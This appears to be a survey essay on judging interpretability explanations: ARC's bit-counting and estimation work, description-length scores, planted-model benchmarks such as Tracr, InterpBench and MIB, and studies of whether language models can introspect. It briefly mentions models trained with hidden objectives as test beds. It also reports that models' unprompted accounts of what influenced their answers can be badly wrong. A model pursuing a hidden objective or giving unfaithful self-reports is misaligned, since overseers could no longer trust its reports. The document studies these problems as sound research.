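With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs could have been TRUE or FALSE, which makes 256 bits. An OR gate with random inputs gives TRUE three quarters of the time, so noticing the OR reduces this to $\log_2(1/0.75) \approx 0.415$ bits per output. The pattern of NOT gates adds 15 bits, one for each of the 15 pairs of matching positions, since each pair could have been the same or different. The seven pairs of gates add 7 more. After that, the output has to be TRUE, so it adds no further bits.

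The third row is only 0.08 bits better than the second, although it contains most of the real reason. Someone searching for explanations by making small changes and keeping those that lowered the score could easily have given up there.

If a network has memorised a list of arbitrary phone numbers, there may be no explanation with a lower total score than the list itself. ARC would then accept the list as a good enough explanation.

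### Estimating behaviour from the weights

ARC has since turned this approach into a contest with random sampling. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on $N$ random inputs and take the mean, which gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by $N$. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), ARC conjectures that a good enough explanation always lets us do at least as well with the same amount of computing. In simplified form, for a network $M$ with weights $\theta$, there is an explanation $\pi$, at most a fixed multiple of the network's size, and an estimator $G$ such that

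$$\big(G(\theta,\pi)-\mathbb{E}[M_\theta(x)]\big)^2 \le \frac{\mathrm{Var}[M_\theta(x)]}{N}.$$

$\pi$ could satisfy this condition by just stating the average. ARC therefore requires the estimator to answer questions chosen at random from a family too large for a short $\pi$ to list all the answers in advance. The lookup tables that defeat causal abstraction exploit a similar loophole.

The estimate also has to be *mechanistic*, which ARC hasn't managed to define formally. Roughly, the estimator must never treat unchecked inputs as if they resembled checked ones. Suppose the known structure suggests an average output of 0, but a hundred of the $2^n$ inputs are checked and all give 1. A sampler would estimate 1, while a mechanistic estimator would give $100/2^n$ until someone supplied a reason to expect the same of the other inputs.

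ARC has achieved this for networks with random weights. The method in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates the means, variances and more complicated correlations of the activations layer by layer, without ever running the network. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic to match the accuracy of sampling, but it was often slower because ARC hadn't optimised the code.

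A network with random weights has learned nothing, so these results test the assumption that its parts are unrelated in the case where it is most likely to hold. The technical paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), lists trained networks, very deep networks, narrow networks and realistic input data as unsolved. ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd have opened a public contest on random networks, where current methods break down as depth increases.

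Explaining a trained network may also require information that is hard to get from its weights. Most cryptographers think it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that studying its code for any reasonable time reveals no more than running it would. A network whose weights were scrambled this way could have a short explanation that nobody could find by studying them. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record structure as it forms. In a 2026 overview of this work, an ARC researcher admitted that they did not fully understand any non-trivial case of finding structure and using it in an estimate.

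### Networks with a few hundred parameters

The best measure of progress on trained networks is *AlgZoo*, a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters that ARC released in January 2026. ARC closely studied three of them, each trained to output the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

The smallest model has ten parameters, reads two numbers, and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. Its output depends on a weighted difference of the two numbers, and the weighting changes between six regions of the input space. ARC's explanation took about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and rough sizes of the parameters, 4 for which number has the larger weighting in four of the regions, and about 22 for the near-perfect balance between the weightings in the other two. These facts were enough to calculate an error rate very close to the measured one.

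ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. For example, if a randomly chosen network would meet the training target once in $2^{40}$ tries, selecting one that does takes 40 bits of optimisation, so an explanation with a total surprise of 40 bits would be enough. For the ten-parameter network, ARC judged that the surprise and the optimisation plausibly match. It thinks it "more-or-less" fully understands a 32-parameter network that handles three numbers.

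The third network has 432 parameters, takes ten numbers as input, and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out approximate formulas for five of its 16 hidden neurons. One tracks the largest number before the latest one, and others use the largest number when one of the recent numbers is left out. Researchers then used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But they could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in the handmade one, and most of the remaining neurons have too many connections to treat separately.

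Formulas for five neurons and a working algorithm would be a good result by the field's usual standards, but ARC counts the explanation as incomplete because nobody can use it to calculate the 95.3%. This seems right to me as a test of full understanding, though a partial explanation can still be useful. GPT-2 small has almost 300,000 times as many parameters as this network.

### Description length for feature dictionaries

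Surprise accounting resembles *minimum description length*, an older idea from statistics. By this standard, the best explanation of some data is the one that gives the shortest message for sending the data to someone else. The message has to contain the explanation and whatever else the recipient needs to reconstruct the data.

*Interpretability as Compression* (2024) proposes description length as a score for sparse autoencoders. These are usually trained to reconstruct activations accurately with few active features, without counting the bits needed to describe the dictionary, the list of directions that the features stand for. The invented example below shows why this omission matters. It covers a million activations from GPT-2 small, uses 8 bits for every number, and leaves out the bits needed to correct reconstruction errors.

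| Method | Dictionary | Activations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send all 768 numbers each time | 0 | 6.14 billion bits | 6.14 billion bits |
| 24,576 features, 50 active at a time | 0.15 billion | 1.13 billion | 1.28 billion |
| A separate feature for every activation | 6.14 billion | 0.02 billion | 6.16 billion |

The last method is as sparse as possible, using one active feature at a time, and it reconstructs the activations perfectly, but it has only memorised the data. Measuring description length reveals this because the dictionary takes as many bits to describe as the activations it replaces. The 24,576-feature dictionary would still give the shortest description even if correcting its errors took another 4.8 billion bits.

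However, the result depends on the amount of data. With only 10,000 activations, using the same dictionary takes about 162 million bits, compared with 61 million for sending the raw numbers. The network hasn't changed, so the score must depend on more than whether the features are real.

A description-length score also depends on how well features describe the content of the activations, whether or not the network uses those features. If "Hong" and "Kong" nearly always appear together, one feature for the pair may give a shorter description than two features, even if later layers respond to each word separately.

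### Is the shortest explanation the true one?

A counting argument gives us good reason to trust short explanations. Fewer than $2^{24}$ messages are 23 bits long or shorter. If the 256 outputs of ARC's circuit had come from coin flips, the chance that any of these messages would predict them all is below $2^{24}/2^{256} = 2^{-232}$. A short explanation that predicts all the outputs therefore almost certainly captures real structure in them, provided we fixed the meaning of the messages before seeing the data.

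The shortest explanation may not be unique. "Add $a$ and $b$, then add $c$" is as long as "add $b$ and $c$, then add $a$", and researchers needed a swap to tell which of the two a network was doing. The shortest account of behaviour can also omit the mechanism. "It outputs the largest number" is 99.92% accurate and shorter than anything Gross and colleagues found about attention. Compact proofs and heuristic explanations avoid this problem by requiring a derivation from the weights.

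Even then, the true reason can score worse than another explanation. The next table shows scores under ARC's method for smaller versions of its circuit, each made in the same way from one half and its negation.

| Inputs | No explanation | "The final gate is an OR" | Full pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 bits | **2.7 bits** | 5 bits |
| 4 | 16 bits | **7.6 bits** | 11 bits |
| 8 | 256 bits | 107.2 bits | **23 bits** |

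The full pattern is the real reason in every row, and it amounts to a proof. But for two or four inputs, the explanation with the lowest score includes only the OR gate and attributes the rest to chance. This is statistically reasonable, since a random two-input circuit ending in OR has about a 32% chance of giving TRUE all four times. The score measures how much the behaviour needs explaining, so the lowest-scoring explanation of a simple behaviour may leave out part of the real reason.

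A short explanation also isn't necessarily one that people can understand, just as a compressed text file is shorter but unreadable. ARC expects that its explanations may be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, because they will be processed by an algorithm rather than read by a person. Such explanations could be enough to estimate how often a model will do something dangerous, but they wouldn't help someone who wants to know what an activation means. Gross and colleagues likewise report that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the network.

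### The choice of language

A more basic objection is that a description's length depends on the language it is written in. The indirect-object circuit could be following the rule "output the name that occurs once" or the rule "output the name that isn't the subject of the last clause". The second rule is easy to state in a language with a word for grammatical subjects. In a language that can only compare and count tokens, the second rule would need a long definition, and the first would be much shorter.

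The standard reply comes from the theory of *Kolmogorov complexity*, which defines the complexity $K(x)$ of an object as the length of the shortest program that outputs it. For any two general-purpose programming languages $U$ and $V$, there is a constant $c$ such that

$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c$$

for every $x$. The constant is the length of a program in $U$ that translates from $V$, and it doesn't depend on $x$. If one explanation of a large network is a million bits shorter than another, switching between ordinary programming languages is unlikely to reverse the order.

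The reply is much weaker for short explanations. A translator can easily take thousands of bits, so the theorem doesn't protect a difference as small as the one between 5 bits and 2.7. ARC's bit counts depend on a similar choice, since they treat every gate and every NOT as an independent coin flip. Suppose instead that half of all circuits were made by joining a circuit to its own negation with an OR. The full pattern would then take one bit to describe, and it would be the shortest explanation even for the two-input circuit.

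ARC points out another drawback of Kolmogorov complexity as a measure of explanation. A random string has nearly the highest complexity possible for its length, yet we can say everything important about it with "it's random". A related measure called *sophistication* counts the part of a description that captures structure but not the part that specifies random details. This is closer to what we want from an explanation of a network, since many details of its weights are accidents of training. But sophistication still requires a choice of language, and no program can calculate either quantity for every string.

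Researchers can choose the description language before they look at the network and count any vocabulary they add later toward the description length, as the autoencoder score does with its dictionary. They can also check whether the ranking of explanations stays the same in another reasonable language. If the ranking changes, the difference in length is poor evidence for either explanation.

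## Benchmarks built on models with known answers

Researchers can use swaps, proofs and bit counts to rank two explanations of GPT-2 small, but they can't check the ranking because nobody knows the correct explanation. If they instead choose an algorithm and build a network that runs it, they know the correct explanation in advance. They can then test an interpretability method, such as an automatic circuit search, by comparing its result with what they built.

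### A program compiled into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) builds models with known answers by using a compiler that turns source code into the weights of a transformer, without any training. The source code is in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An operation that treats each token separately becomes an MLP, and one that moves information between positions becomes an attention head.

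One of their programs calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each token with 1 if it is an "x" and 0 if it isn't. For each position, the second line selects that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the marks over the selected positions. The table shows these steps for the input "x a c x".

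| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Selected positions | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr works out which values each variable can take, builds a component for each operation, and assigns the components to layers. The first line of the program becomes an MLP that works as a lookup table and writes its result to a dedicated coordinate of the residual stream. The other two lines become one attention head. Its queries and keys give equal weight to every position up to the current one, and its values copy the `is_x` coordinate, so at the last "x" it computes (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 1/2.

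The finished network has a residual stream of 14 numbers. Twelve describe the input, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. Tracr's networks always start with attention and end with an MLP, so this one has a first attention layer and a final MLP that do nothing. The function of every component is known, so a method that assigns one to the first attention layer is wrong.

The network is also much easier to interpret than a trained one. Most of its weights are zero, each variable has its own coordinates, and there is no superposition. A method that inspected one coordinate at a time would do well on this network but fail on GPT-2 small. Lindner and colleagues therefore recommend treating tests on compiled networks as a minimum requirement.

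They also tried to make the networks more realistic by squeezing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The "x" counter still worked with six dimensions instead of 14. A network that sorts numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its program no longer described exactly how it worked. Its activations had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the original's, where 1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction. The original network had used a separate coordinate for each position a number could move to, while the compressed one seemed to encode the position as a single quantity.

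### Retraining the network to look natural

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, start from a known circuit and train an ordinary-looking transformer to carry it out. Their collection has 86 networks, 85 of them based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. For the "x" counter, they assign `is_x` to an MLP and `frac_prevs` to a randomly chosen head in the next layer. Training then penalises three kinds of error:

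1. a wrong answer on an ordinary input;
2. after a swap in an assigned component, any answer that differs from the program's answer after the same swap;
3. after a swap in any other component, any change to the correct answer.

Earlier work on inducing causal structure used the first two penalties. Gupta and colleagues added the third because, without it, components outside the circuit still affected the output even when the assigned components passed every swap test.

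The resulting weights resemble those of normally trained networks. For the "x" counter, the KL divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) from a normally trained network's weights was 0.16 for the retrained network and 6.87 for the compiled one. Circuit searches also gave results closer to those for normally trained networks when run on the retrained networks. Gupta and colleagues removed whatever ACDC rejected at various thresholds and recorded the remaining accuracy. Across five programs, these accuracies had a correlation with those of normally trained networks of 0.80 for the retrained networks and 0.57 for the compiled ones.

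The answer key is less certain than Tracr's, however. In the "x" counter, swapping either assigned component always changed the output, while swapping any other component changed it at most 9% of the time. But setting one of the unassigned heads to zero changed the output 43% of the time. When the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with its average value, no answers were within 0.05 of the right one, and only 84% were within 0.25, a wide margin for an answer between 0 and 1. They point out that removing so many components at once can push a network into states it never normally reaches, and they expect the same of natural models. That explanation is reasonable, but the circuit treated as correct still fails a test that researchers often use to judge circuits.

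The key also identifies only whole attention heads. It shows which head computes the fraction, but not how much of that computation depends on where the head attends and how much on what it copies.

Researchers can still use these networks to settle some comparisons that they can't settle with natural models. When methods were scored against circuits found by hand, ACDC looked about as good as subnetwork probing, which learns which components to keep. On 16 of the InterpBench networks, ACDC was clearly better than subnetwork probing at identifying the circuit's connections (p ≈ 0.0004). It was statistically indistinguishable from *edge attribution patching with integrated gradients* (EAP-IG), which estimates each connection's effect from gradients instead of measuring it.

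EAP, a simpler version of that method, did much worse. This may be partly due to the benchmark, since Gupta and colleagues found unusually small gradients in their networks, possibly because they had trained the networks until they passed every swap.

*FIND*, a 2023 benchmark by Schwettmann and colleagues, gives the explainer a black box containing a function that the benchmark's designers know. The explainer chooses inputs, sees the outputs, and describes the function. In an invented example, the function doubles every number except those between 10 and 20, which it leaves unchanged. An explainer that tries only 1, 5 and 100 will answer "it doubles the input", and the benchmark can penalise this answer because its designers know about the exception. The task resembles labelling a neuron from the text that activates it. But the explainer has no weights or activations to examine, so a good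 score is evidence that it can run experiments and describe behaviour, not that it can find a mechanism.

### Swaps as a stand-in for the answer

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), tests methods on language models trained in the usual way, which have no known correct explanation. It scores the methods by the effect of swapping parts of the model. The models are GPT-2 small and three newer open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks include identifying indirect objects, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. A private test set contains names that don't appear in the public data, which makes memorisation less useful.

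Half of the benchmark is about circuits. Each method ranks the model's connections by importance. The benchmark keeps the top 0.1%, then the top 0.2%, and so on up to all of them, and feeds everything outside the circuit with activations from a contrasting prompt that has a different answer. If $m$ is the gap between the logits of the right answer and the contrasting one, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ is

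$$f(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $\varnothing$ means that every connection carries the contrasting prompt. Suppose that $m$ is 4 for the full network, −4 with everything replaced, and 2 for the circuit. The circuit's faithfulness is then (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75. The main score is the *circuit–model distance*,

$$\mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1-f(C_k)\big|\,dk,$$

where $k$ is the share of connections in the circuit. A score of 0 is perfect.

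Randomly ranked connections scored between 0.68 and 0.75. A form of EAP-IG did best overall, scoring between 0.00 and 0.22 on the 11 combinations of model and task. Methods that selected whole components instead of connections did worse, often scoring around 0.3, because including a component means including all its outgoing connections.

By this definition, half of the score comes from circuits that keep more than half of the network. Even if a circuit with 1% of the connections recovered nothing, it would add only about 0.01 to the total. The score is a fair test of whether a method ranks connections well, but circuits small enough for a person to understand hardly affect it.

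The other half of MIB tests how well methods locate where a model stores the variables of a proposed algorithm, and scores them by IIA. For multiple-choice questions, the algorithm finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. The table gives the results for Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model. Each cell shows the average over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

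| What the experimenter swaps | Position of the answer | Letter of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 77% (93%) | 95% (97%) |
| Selected raw coordinates | 63% (84%) | 84% (99%) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 51% (65%) | 73% (90%) |
| The entire activation | 44% (77%) | 61% (100%) |

DAS did best on average, which is expected because it is the only method that learns its directions from the proposed algorithm. Surprisingly, sparse autoencoder features generally did worse across the tasks than the raw coordinates they are supposed to improve on.

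The method in the bottom row swaps the entire activation, which requires no understanding of what is in it. Yet in the best layer it moved the letter every time and beat DAS. That layer is presumably a late one, where the activation already contains the answer, as in the Pythia swaps. Reporting only the best layer would give a perfect score to a method that had isolated nothing.

Mueller and colleagues looked for a variable that records whether to carry a one in addition. Every method scored at chance on Gemma-2, and DAS reached only 65% in the best layer of Llama-3.1. They suggest that these models may have no such variable, or may store it nonlinearly. The low scores could therefore mean either that the methods missed the variable or that it doesn't exist. If the network had been compiled from a program, the programmer would know which was true.

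High scores can also be hard to interpret. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an open competition that used MIB. Adding a nonlinear step to DAS raised its average IIA on Llama-3.1 from 75% to 84% for a city's continent and from 58% to 70% for its country. Arad and colleagues cite Sutter and colleagues' result about flexible maps and ask for more controls, since a map may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model.

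The competition's best circuits for GPT-2 small scored 2.43 on MIB's other circuit measure, which averages $f$ instead of its distance from 1. On average, they moved the output towards the right answer more than twice as far as the full network did. Such circuits could help someone improve a model's performance, but they differ too much from the network to explain it well.

### Testing sparse autoencoders

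Sparse autoencoders have also disappointed on benchmarks other than MIB. *SAEBench* (2025), by Karvonen and colleagues, tests them in more detail. In one test, *sparse probing*, a probe classifies text, for example by its language or by the profession of the person it describes, using only a few of the autoencoder's features. If it succeeds with very few, some of the features probably correspond closely to the concept. Other tests check whether the features' labels predict their activations, or whether changing features can remove particular knowledge from the model.

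None of these tests can compare the features with the concepts the model uses, because no one has a list of those concepts. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), an audit of SAEBench, therefore calls the benchmark's metrics proxies.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *SynthSAEBench* that benchmarks based on language models are too noisy to show whether a new autoencoder design is an improvement. They generate artificial activations from features they choose, so they know exactly which features should be active. Some of these features tend to occur together or belong to broader categories. The matching-pursuit autoencoder reconstructed these activations more accurately by exploiting interference between features, without learning the true ones. On a language model, where the true features are unknown, the better reconstruction could easily have been taken as evidence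 of a better design.

*AxBench* (2025), by Wu and colleagues, tests methods on two practical tasks, concept detection and steering. In concept detection, a method must recognise from the activations whether a text involves a given concept. In steering, it must change the activations so that the model's answer includes the concept. A language model generates the examples by answering instructions with and without the concept. A judge scores the steered answers on whether they include the concept, follow the instruction, and are fluent.

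Sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines at both steering the model and detecting concepts. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the model best. One of the best detectors used the direction found by subtracting the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it.

The steering result is discouraging for controlling models with autoencoder features, but its implications for explanations are less clear. A prompt can steer a model well without explaining anything about its activations, and an autoencoder feature can fail to steer because someone chose the wrong feature or labeled it badly. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) presents evidence of such failures. With a supervised procedure for choosing and labeling features, autoencoders came close to LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that trains a small number of added weights.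 Some of the poor performance therefore came from how people had picked the features rather than from the features themselves. Jørgensen and Hansen call this a partial rebuttal, which seems right, since avoiding supervision was much of the attraction of sparse autoencoders.

### Scores that a random network can earn

When the correct explanation isn't known, we need to check whether a method could get the same score on a model with nothing to explain. One control is to run the method on a network with random weights.

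Adebayo and colleagues made this control well known in 2018 with *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier. When the team replaced a classifier's trained weights with random ones, some popular methods produced nearly the same maps. Those maps still traced the outlines of objects and looked convincing, but they couldn't have been showing what the network had learned.

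*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), by Heap and colleagues, applies the control to sparse autoencoders. In many cases, autoencoders trained on random transformers got automatic labelling scores similar to those of autoencoders trained on trained transformers. This can happen because a random transformer still turns different tokens into different activations, so an autoencoder can find a feature that fires on "June" and a language model can label it correctly. The label accurately describes the activation's content but doesn't describe anything the transformer learned.

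The features of trained models may still be meaningful despite this finding. A trained model might have features for "months of the year" or "sarcasm" while a random one has only features for single words, and both could get the same average score. To show the difference, a benchmark would have to compare what the labels are about, or test whether the features affect the output as their labels imply.

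Tests based on interventions need the control too, since Sutter and colleagues' most flexible alignment maps scored well even on untrained networks.

### Do results on planted models transfer?

The only benchmarks with an answer key use models that nobody would otherwise care about. To have an answer key, someone has to specify the model's computation, and people train language models because nobody knows how to write down what these models do. Better engineering may still narrow the gap between the models that have answer keys and the models that people care about.

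So far, more realistic models have come with less certain answers. The compiled "x" counter has a complete answer key, down to what each number in the residual stream means. Compression made the key to the sorting network inexact, and retraining left a key that covers only whole components and holds only for some kinds of intervention. For GPT-2 small, the only key is the published circuit, and Gupta and colleagues found that some heads outside it affect the model's answer more than some heads inside it. Other researchers keep the model realistic by training a language model to have a hidden objective. They know what the model is supposed to pursue, but not which activations are responsible.

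The best argument that results on planted models transfer to large language models is that planted models are easier to explain, because they are small, do one thing, and are known to contain a correct circuit. A method that fails on them should therefore fail on a large language model too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso similarly argue that an autoencoder design that can't recover features that are directions by construction is unlikely to work on a real model. Their artificial data also reproduces several problems that researchers first noticed in language models, such as good reconstruction alongside poor features, which suggests that failures on this data are relevant to real models.

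This argument is a reason to reject methods that fail, but only a weak reason to trust methods that pass. It also assumes that planted models are easier in every way that matters. MIB provides a partial check on this assumption. Mueller and colleagues planted an indirect-object circuit in a small network and ran the same methods on it and on natural models. They scored the methods on the planted network by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random connection from the true circuit above a random connection outside it.

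| Method | Planted circuit (AUROC, higher is better) | GPT-2 small (CMD, lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 (CMD, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Measuring each connection by patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

EAP-IG ranked first on the planted circuit and did very well on both natural models, which supports the view that results on planted circuits transfer to natural models. But patching each connection did worse than random on the planted circuit and got the best score of all on GPT-2 small, so anyone who had used the planted circuit to screen methods would have rejected it. Information flow routes, which look for similar vectors instead of intervening, did fairly well on the planted circuit but barely beat random rankings on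 Qwen-2.5.

Across all ten methods that Mueller and colleagues ran on these three networks, the rank correlation between the planted score and the natural one is about 0.65 for Qwen-2.5 and roughly zero for GPT-2 small. A correlation of 1 would mean that the methods ranked in the same order on both scores. Leaving out the patching method raises the GPT-2 figure to about 0.35. Mueller and colleagues ran patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and the smaller sample may explain some of its erratic results.

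Rankings of methods can change from one planted model to another. EAP did far worse than EAP-IG on the 16 InterpBench networks, but on MIB's planted circuit EAP scored 0.73, slightly above the 0.71 of the EAP-IG variant that did best on natural models.

Ten methods and one planted circuit are too few for a firm conclusion. AUROC also measures whether a method found the right connections, while CMD measures whether the connections it found reproduce the model's behaviour. Many circuits can reproduce the same behaviour, so a method could get an excellent CMD on GPT-2 small with the wrong circuit. The weak correlation might therefore mean that results on planted models don't transfer, or that CMD is a poor measure of whether a circuit is correct. Calculating both scores on many planted networks would help separate these explanations by showing how often a circuit with a good CMD is correct.

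## A model's reports about its own internal states

Researchers can check an explanation of a planted model against the mechanism someone built into it. With a language model, they can also ask the model what is happening inside it. It will usually answer fluently, but its training text includes many people's descriptions of their own thoughts, so it can produce a plausible description whether or not that description is accurate. To use these answers as explanations, researchers need a way to tell a correct report from a good guess.

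### Conditions for a correct report

The Anthropic study *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) counts a report as introspective only if it meets four conditions.

1. *Accuracy*: the report describes the internal state correctly.
2. *Grounding*: the report depends causally on that state, so a different state would have led to a different report. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is right, but it learned the phrase in training and didn't inspect anything.
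3. *Internality*: the influence stays inside the network and doesn't pass through text the model has already written. A model that someone has steered towards one topic may work this out after a few sentences, but so could anyone else reading them.
4. *Metacognitive representation*: the model registers the state as a state before it puts it into words. Suppose an experimenter stimulates the direction for "love" and asks what the model is thinking about. The model may begin "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and then say "love" only because that word is now the most likely one.

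Lindsey didn't test the fourth condition directly. Instead, he asked questions that the model can't answer just by outputting the stimulated word, such as whether it notices anything unexpected.

A model's report can match an internal state even when the report is caused by something else in the model that occurs alongside that state. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) describes this problem, called *causal bypassing*, which Morris and Plunkett raised in 2025. For example, training that makes a model prefer risky bets might separately teach it to call itself bold. Removing the preference would then leave the description unchanged.

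Other researchers define introspection differently. Comsa and Shanahan require only that the report be accurate and that the state it describes helped cause it. Song and colleagues object that a model could meet this definition by reading its own transcript. They require the model to use a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Lindsey finds their definition more convincing, and it has the practical advantage of suggesting an experiment.

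### Better than an outsider

A model has *privileged access* if it can explain itself better than another model can with the same evidence. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned one model to predict how it would behave in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) takes this to suggest that the first model had information its behaviour alone didn't reveal.

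A model can give that information without examining any internal state. If you ask it how it would answer a question, it can work out the answer in the usual way and describe the result. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, note that Binder and colleagues allowed for this possibility. Song and colleagues proposed another explanation, which Lindsey summarises: a model predicts other models better the more they resemble it, and it resembles itself most. Once Song and colleagues took resemblance into account, they found that models had no further advantage in predicting themselves.

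Song and colleagues also compared models' judgements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with the probabilities the models assigned to sentences. A model's judgements tracked its own probabilities no better than they tracked other models' probabilities. Barez and colleagues reported a similar result in 2026 for sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. Models predicted their own temperature no better than they predicted other models'.

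*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) has the best evidence in favor of self-reports. Its experiments measured how much an explanation helped other models predict what the explained model would do. A model's explanations of itself helped more than explanations from models of other families, even stronger ones. Some of this advantage may come from a model seeing its own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce any, also had it. Still, the experiments didn't include the harder test of an outside explainer closely related to the explained model, so they can't show whether the advantage comes from a model's access to its own internal states or from its similarity to the model being explained.

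The outsider can also be much simpler than a language model. In a 2025 experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, a model saw sentences with labels computed from its own activations, then predicted the labels of new sentences. It did well, which suggested that it could read its activations. But Singh and colleagues trained small classifiers on the input embeddings alone, before any layer had processed them, and these matched or beat the model when the labels came from the main directions of variation in its activations. Ji-An and colleagues also took labels from a probe for ethical violations. When Singh and colleagues trained that probe on shuffled labels, so that its direction no longer matched any property of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label.

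The same problem appeared in a study of conflicts between a model's stored knowledge and the claims in its prompt. The model had to classify its internal conflict into one of three groups, and the correct labels were derived from its internals. For one set of labels, Gemma-3-27B was right 48% of the time. A linear probe given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 57% of the time, so predicting the labels didn't require access to the model's internals.

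### Training a model to explain its own computations

Most of these studies test models' reports about their behaviour, but Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested explanations of activations in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They froze a target model, fine-tuned a copy of it as the explainer, and trained other models on the same explanations for comparison. In the first task, the explainer received a direction from the target's latent space in place of a word and had to describe the text that activates that direction. The reference answers were automatically generated labels for sparse autoencoder features.

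The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. A language model judged the descriptions of new features against the reference labels. The explainers had not seen whole activations or differences between two activations in training. For these, the score is the correlation between real and simulated activations, multiplied by 100.

| Explainer | New features | Whole activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
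| Llama-3.1-8B (same as the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, activations aligned first | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, not aligned | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |

A copy of the target easily beat Qwen and the much larger 70-billion-parameter Llama, but Llama-3-8B, an earlier release of nearly the same model, did just as well. Teaching the larger Llama to translate the target's activations into its own coordinates before training also closed much of the gap. Li and colleagues conclude that a model explains better when its activations are similar to the target's. I think they are right, and that "privileged access" overstates the result. The copy does well because it already uses almost the same latent space as the target, and so does its predecessor.

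The reference labels are also imperfect. The trained explainer's descriptions predicted activations slightly better than the labels it had learned from (45.1 against 43.3).

Two other tasks had firmer reference answers because Li and colleagues got them by experiment. In one, the explainer had to predict how patching in an activation from "Rome is the capital of" would affect the target model's output for "Paris is the capital of". In the other, it had to say whether removing a hint from a multiple-choice question would change the target's answer. With Qwen3-8B as the target, a trained copy of Qwen predicted the patching result exactly 64% of the time, and a trained Llama did so 54% of the time. On the hint task, they scored 83% and 58%, respectively.

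Without training, Qwen scored 5% and 9%. It predicted that the hint would matter in only 8.6% of cases, although Li and colleagues had balanced the questions so that it mattered in about half. A language model's unprompted account of what influenced its answer can therefore be badly wrong even when the model can learn to give a better one. But a copy of Qwen could predict a hint's effect by answering the question with and without it, so success on this task doesn't show that the copy learned to observe its own internal workings. Llama was also the only other model trained for comparison, so the copy may have done better because it resembles Qwen more closely than Llama does.

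*Would this change your answer?* (2026) compared almost the same two models on a different task. It trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge claims about how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. Each model was trained on claims about itself and, separately, on claims about the other. Training helped in both cases, but each model's behaviour was judged as well by the other model as by itself. Such claims may depend on general patterns that any model can learn from examples, whereas patching results depend on details of one network.

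### Inserting a known thought

Lindsey put a known state into a model, then asked the model whether it detected that state. This method, called *concept injection*, works as follows for a given word.

1. Record the activation just before the model answers "Tell me about" that word, and subtract the average for other words. The difference, $v$, stands for the concept.
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into it and will do so on half of the trials.
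3. Ask whether it detects one and what it is about. On injection trials, replace the activation $h$ at one layer with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength.

A trial counted as a success if the model said it detected an injected concept, named the concept, claimed to notice it before using the word, and stayed coherent. With 50 random words, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard Claude models never claimed to detect one.

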